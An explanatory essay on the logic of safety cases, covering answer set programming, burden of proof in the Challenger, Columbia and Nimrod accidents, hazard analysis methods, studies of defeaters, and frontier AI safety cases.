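The logic behind the solver lies between intuitionistic and classical logic. According to *Answer Set Programming Made Easy* (2021), answer set programming rests on the logic of *here-and-there*, which is intuitionistic logic restricted to Kripke models with two stages, "here" and a later stage "there". An answer set, or stable model, is a set of claims that satisfies the program when we place it at both stages, but no longer does if we remove one or more claims only from "here". This second condition excludes claims that nothing in the program supports. *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008) proves that this definition picks out exactly the stable models.

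Here-and-there logic lies strictly between intuitionistic and classical logic. Every intuitionistic theorem holds in it, because its two-stage models are a special kind of Kripke model. Every theorem of here-and-there logic also holds classically, because a model with the same claims at both stages is an assignment of true and false.

- *It is weaker than classical logic.* If A holds only at "there", then neither A nor not-A holds at "here", so excluded middle fails.
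- *It is stronger than intuitionistic logic.* It proves "not-A or not-not-A". If A holds at "there", then not-not-A holds at "here", and otherwise not-A does. An intuitionistic model can have two possible futures, with A established in only one of them, and then neither alternative holds at the start.

The solver's logic would matter if someone wrote the completeness claim as a rule instead of leaving it as a single unit. Let h mean that a listed hazard is present and s that the system is safe. The engineers have dealt with the hazards, so the program contains the rule "if h, then s". The table shows the result of adding the completeness claim in different forms.

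| Completeness claim | Result in answer set programming | Result in classical logic |
|---|---|---|
| h or s | One answer set, which contains s | s |
| If s has no proof, then h | No answer set | s |
| If s is proved false, then h | One answer set, which is empty | s |

If we replace both kinds of negation with the classical one, the three forms mean the same thing. In answer set programming, only the strong completeness claim in the first row supports the verdict "safe". The second form excludes every set without s, because leaving s out would make h true and h implies s. It also gives no support for s, so no answer set remains. This is how "not unsafe" without a proof of "safe" appears in such a program. The third form has no effect, because nobody has proved s false, and the system's safety remains unsupported.

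### The cost of checking

Bloomfield and Rushby advised against intuitionistic logic partly because checking every step for excluded middle would be very onerous. For formal proofs, computers can do most of the checking. Lean has a command that lists the axioms on which a theorem depends, and Rocq has a similar one. Lean derives excluded middle from an axiom of choice, so the axiom to look for is choice. This check can give false alarms, since Lean's library uses classical principles even where a constructive proof exists. In Agda, anyone who wants to use excluded middle has to prove it for the particular statement or postulate it.

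For propositional arguments, a tool could do better by using a procedure described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes any propositional formula and produces either an intuitionistic proof or a Kripke model in which the formula fails. Applied to the premises about doubts D1 and D2, it would produce a model showing that H does not follow intuitionistically. The reviewers could then decide whether they needed to know which doubt was unjustified.

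None of these tools can detect excluded middle in a premise written in ordinary language. Suppose the justification for a step reads, "The guard is either closed or not, and we have dealt with both cases." If the developers enter the step in Agda as a postulate, Agda can flag it as an unproved assumption but can't detect that the justification depends on excluded middle. Clarissa/ASCE doesn't export the sentence as logic, because it records only objects, properties and environments, and its validity check doesn't cover written justifications. An automatic check of the exported rules would find only definite clauses and report no use of excluded middle, which would be correct for the rules but misleading about the safety case, because the written justification does use it.

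Murugesan and colleagues have added language models to the tool to extract the objects, properties and environments from each claim, though they describe this support as limited. A language model could also search the justifications for phrases such as "either closed or not". Someone who knows the press would still have to check whether it has a sensor that can detect which is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby are right that finding every use of excluded middle in an ordinary safety case would take a lot of work. But by Glivenko's theorem, the assessor doesn't have to find them all. She can accept the propositional steps as they stand and ask the developers to justify one inference at the top, from "not unsafe" to "safe". She also has to check whether the evidence for any claim about an unlimited range of circumstances, such as "the press is safe at all speeds", covers the whole range at once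 or only one case at a time.

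## Which way of arguing guards better against missed hazards

The engineers who overlooked oil on the warehouse floor would have overlooked it in either logic. The practical question is whether people notice more hazards when they try to show that a system is safe or that it is unsafe. Engineers who argue for safety may collect only favourable evidence. If they try to prove the system unsafe instead, somebody may take their failure as proof that it is safe. Official inquiries into the accidents to the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the British aircraft Nimrod describe both problems.

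### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would seal too slowly in the cold. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and some hot gas had leaked past them. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). A NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986). Thiokol's managers conferred for half an hour and reversed the advice. A joint failed soon after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

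Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Commission that they had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was not safe. Robert Lund, the vice president who first presented the advice and then changed his mind, said much the same. He and his colleagues had tried to find a way to prove that the motor would not work, but could not. Both said that in a normal review the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly.

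Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved the seals would fail, because five of them held. A seal that fails one time in six is far too dangerous to fly, but nobody can prove in advance that it will fail on a particular day. The engineers had evidence that the risk was too high, but the managers wanted evidence that failure was certain. "Safe" and "unsafe" were therefore not exact opposites in that meeting, because a flight that was not "unsafe" in the managers' sense could still be far from safe.

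A second dispute that night was about ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, did not know where the ice would go when the engines lit. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as advice against launching. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. This finding is about the ice, which did not cause the accident. The evidence that the burden of proof was also reversed for the seals is the testimony of Boisjoly and Lund.

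Rockwell reported that the claim "it is safe to fly" was unsupported. The consequences of such a report depend on the rule used to make the decision.

| What the evidence establishes | Rule: launch only if shown safe | Rule: launch unless shown unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The launch is safe | Launch | Launch |
| The launch is unsafe | Do not launch | Do not launch |
| Neither | Do not launch | Launch |

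The rules differ only in the last row, which is where both the ice and the seals belonged. "Launch unless shown unsafe" applies negation as failure to the claim that the launch is unsafe, so missing data count in favour of launching. In eliminative argumentation, a doubt counts against the claim of safety until someone eliminates it. Thiokol would have had to eliminate the doubt "unless the seals are too slow in the cold", and it had no data below 53°F to do that. Challenger is thus a warning about "launch unless shown unsafe". It is little evidence against looking for reasons why a system might be unsafe, since the engineers had done that and found the right one.

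The first rule also has a drawback. No contractor can guarantee that a rocket is safe, so if NASA had demanded certainty, no shuttle would ever have flown. Whichever side has to prove its case needs to know what level of risk it must prove.

### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of foam from the external fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted images of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to argue that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence most likely to reveal it. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and its crew of seven died.

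Something similar had happened before Challenger. Boisjoly testified that he and a colleague had been trying since the previous October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back, and that people on the call then asked him for data he did not have. Engineers who have to prove danger need tests or images, and the people who want to fly often decide whether the engineers get them. Putting the burden of proof on those who want approval works better in this respect, because they then have a reason to pay for the evidence.

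A long record of safe returns made the foam easier to dismiss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) notes that the design requirements did not allow the tank to shed any debris. But debris struck Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. In its chapter on the organisation, CAIB judged that managers and engineers had been "clearly overconfident" in the events before the accident.

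### Nimrod

The Nimrod had a safety case meant to show that the aircraft was safe. Fuel reached a hot pipe in a bay under the fuselage, and the resulting fire killed all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official review. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added. The hot pipe, Hazard H73, was in both.

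According to Haddon-Cave's summary, BAE Systems gave its customer, a team at the Ministry of Defence, the impression that it had finished the work while hazards were still open. The ministry's team later dealt with these hazards itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without reading any of the manufacturer's reports.

The hazard that destroyed the aircraft, H73, was already on the list. In a hazard decomposition, the claim that the list was complete would have been true as far as this fire was concerned. The argument lacked the premise that the aircraft was safe when H73 was present. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the top claim would have stayed unsupported until the claim about each listed hazard was supported, so a positive argument with strict rules could have stopped the sign-off. But the same rules let developers accept a doubt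 as a residual risk if they judge it small enough, and a team willing to call H73 tolerable could have used that exception.

A complacent team using eliminative argumentation could just as easily have crossed out the doubt "unless fuel reaches the hot pipe". The accident therefore favours neither method, but it shows that a prior belief in safety affects how people treat even known hazards.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults of military safety cases, including arguing that a platform is safe without examining why hazards might make it unsafe, and leaving out the people who know the equipment. The air crew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base were the people most likely to know about fuel leaks, but none of them had any part in its safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Lord Cullen had reported similar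 faults in railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", and he agreed with two researchers at the University of York that the cases should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". The new wording directs attention to the risks, but it doesn't solve the completeness problem, because "the risks" has to mean all of them. The new name did not catch on. The manual of Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, has a chapter on pitfalls from the Nimrod case but still calls the documents safety cases.

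### Leveson's criticism and Hawkins's reply

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her objections under three headings. The first is confirmation bias. The second is after-the-fact assurance, in which engineers write the case once the design is finished and expensive to change. The third is paperwork, in which they write the case because a regulator requires a document. These problems reinforce one another. For example, a team that starts its safety case a month before delivery is under pressure to conclude that the system is safe and to dismiss doubts that would require a new design.

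Several researchers have responded with new notations, including eliminative argumentation. Richard Hawkins of the University of York thinks that the existing notations are good enough and that engineers need a better process. In his method, they develop the argument one level at a time. After writing each level, they list the significant challenges to it and deal with those before continuing. They can rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence, set conditions on how people operate the system, or monitor the system in use. People who did not write the safety case also review it, and the authors update it for as long as the system is in service.

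Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the hazard log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The first round produces five challenges.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory | Argue that the process for writing and checking the document is sound |
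| Users may modify the pump | Rebut it with tests showing that nobody can tamper with the pump |
| Users may not follow the guide | Train them and audit how they use the pump |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Argue that the hazard analysis was sound, and collect reports of new hazards from users |
| Patients using earlier pumps had allergic reactions to the materials | Add allergic reaction to the log and to the argument |

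The last two rows concern missed hazards. The engineers could name the allergic reaction because somebody had recorded it with earlier pumps. After they add it, the general doubt about the log remains, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest answering that qualified people followed a rigorous procedure. The user reports are a better answer because they can correct the list, although a patient may have to suffer the new hazard first.

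Hawkins's top claim is positive, but he insists that the engineers not assume it. They test each level of the argument by looking for reasons against it, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby advise and to how industry uses eliminative argumentation. His answer to Leveson's second objection is convincing, since a challenge raised during design can still change the design. His answer to confirmation bias is weaker, because he asks the engineers to challenge their own work and, to keep the task manageable, to concentrate on challenges that matter. A team that takes a clean floor for granted will not count oil among them. He chose the pump and its challenges himself as an illustration, and he leaves more complex examples and trials by independent developers to future work.

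### Three ways to search for hazards

A hazard list comes from a hazard analysis, and the kind of analysis may matter more than the direction of the argument built on it. The table lists three methods that engineers commonly use, the last of which Leveson developed.

| Method | What the engineers go through | A question it raises about the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) | Each component and the ways it can fail | What happens if the brake pads wear out? |
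| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Each quantity in the design, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" | What happens if the wheels have less grip than intended? |
| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | Each command that a controller gives, and when giving, withholding or mistiming it is dangerous | When does the brake command come too late to protect a person? |

Oil on the floor is not a component failure, so a team that used only FMEA could easily miss it. In a HAZOP, "less grip" covers oil, water and ice even if nobody thinks of them separately, as long as the team has included grip among the quantities. STPA would lead the team to ask why a command given 3 metres from a person might be too late, and poor grip is one answer. Both positive and refutational arguments can use the results of all three methods.

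A company can estimate how many hazards its analyses miss by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose the first team lists 40 hazards and the second lists 30, with 24 on both lists.

1. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 hazards, or 60%.
2. If it found the same share of all the hazards, its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 50.
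3. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 hazards.
4. An estimated four hazards are on neither list.

The second step is the weak one because some hazards are obvious to everybody and others to nobody. Two teams with similar training will therefore produce lists that overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. If both teams imagine a clean floor, the oil does not affect the calculation. The estimate is more believable if the teams think differently, so a company could ask one team to argue that the vehicle is safe and the other to argue that it is unsafe. The company would benefit from comparing their lists whichever approach is better.

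The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, for instance when a camera cannot recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers make known hazardous scenarios less dangerous by changing the design or limiting where the vehicle may drive. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the leak, the oily floor would have been an unknown hazardous scenario.

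The standard thus requires a developer to argue that whatever is missing from the list causes little enough harm, not that the list is complete. One way to support this argument is to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. Good and Turing, whose measure of evidence Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, also proposed a way to do this: the chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a fleet has logged 5,000 braking events and ten surface conditions have appeared once each, the chance that the next event involves a new condition is about 10/5,000, or 0.2%. This works only if the vehicles record surface conditions in enough detail to tell them apart and the surroundings stay the same. The estimate also does not measure how dangerous the new condition will be.

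### Studies of defeaters

Supporters of eliminative argumentation want to know whether looking for defeaters improves a safety case, but studies so far have mostly measured whether one source of defeaters agrees with another. The CERN study, for example, compared its team's defeaters with those of the accelerator's experts.

*CoDefeater* compared defeaters from people with defeaters from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers used 61 claims with 103 defeaters from the CERN case, and six claims from a case about a small drone's battery, for which a team member who knew the field had listed 20 defeaters. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no description of the system, and asked for every defeater it could find. Two of the researchers then separately judged how well its answers matched the human lists.

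GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters that people had identified, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17 (14%). It dates from 2022, and current models are far more capable, so they would probably do better.

The model missed 17 defeaters and had particular trouble with those that questioned an assumption hidden in the claim. One CERN claim was about a system that monitors a 10 MHz signal for loss. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might mislead the system. The model did not question the choice of signal. The oily floor was the same kind of oversight.

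When the researchers asked for further defeaters in the battery case, the model supplied five reasonable ones that the expert's list lacked. One was that birds might attack the drone and force it to keep dodging, which does happen. The expert's list therefore contained at most 20 of 25 reasonable defeaters, or 80%, even for a claim as narrow as having enough charge to finish a mission. The model also produced repetitions and far-fetched doubts, such as budget constraints, so someone still had to pick out the useful ones.

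A more recent study, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), shows how little is known about the way engineers find defeaters in practice. It reviewed 46 papers and found that work on defeaters was largely ad hoc. Engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out who raised a doubt, how they found it and why somebody dismissed it. Without those details, a diagram with a hundred crossed-out doubts may look thorough, but a reader cannot judge how complete it is, because the doubts could have come from a systematic search or from whatever occurred to the engineers at the time. Gohar and colleagues warn that such gaps also make it possible to game an audit and project false confidence.

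They propose a standard card for each defeater that records these details, what the engineers did about it, and what risk remains. They tried the cards on two systems to show that the idea is workable, and left tests with users for later. The cards should make a search easier to judge, but it is unknown whether they lead engineers to find more hazards.

None of these studies gave comparable engineers the same system and asked some to argue that it was safe and others to refute the claim that it was unsafe. The CERN team used a single method, *CoDefeater* compared a model with people, and the industrial reports have no control group. The claim that refutation catches more hazards therefore rests on the psychology of confirmation bias and on accidents such as the Nimrod's. Both are reasons to take the claim seriously, but they do not show how large the effect is or that it persists when engineers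 know their managers want a favourable answer.

An experiment could measure the effect directly. The organisers would plant known hazards in a realistic design, including some that depend on unstated assumptions, and assign teams to the two methods at random. Suppose that teams making a positive argument find 60% of the planted hazards and teams using refutation find 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 150 opportunities to find a hazard under each method, or eight teams per method if the design contains 20 hazards. In practice they would need more teams, because a good team tends to find most of the hazards and a poor one few. The experiment would be expensive but possible. The organisers should also count false alarms, since a method that produces hundreds of trivial doubts could hide the serious ones.

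### Frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced AI models face an extreme version of the problem, because they cannot list everything a general-purpose model might do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument, which tries to show that a model lacks the ability to cause some harm. The top claim was that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims were that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

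These claims are all negative, so an intuitionist can establish them by refutation as easily as a classical logician can. They are difficult to establish because they must hold "in any realistic setting". Even if testers find no case in which a model helps an attacker, a more skilled user may find one later with a different prompt or better tools.

The same paper includes a calculation for a small part of the case, which had seven components that all had to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3%. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can justify 99.3% for a claim about what people will do with a model in future.

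The paper suggests that several sub-arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent arguments with 80% confidence each would together give 96%, since both would have to fail. But if both rely on the assumption that the testers tried hard enough, they can fail together. The paper also recommends that outsiders look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. It proposes using language models to simulate a panel of experts who estimate probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though the whole panel might miss the same hazard, as GPT-3.5 missed the assumptions in the CERN claims.

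In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer make an inability argument. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. When the evidence leaves such a claim open, taking precautions is safer than treating missing proof of danger as a reason to launch, as NASA's managers had done.

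The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so developers can argue from inability less often and have to rely more on safeguards. They then need a different list, one of ways someone might get around the safeguards. Outside testers can test that list directly by trying to get past the safeguards in ways the developers have not thought of.
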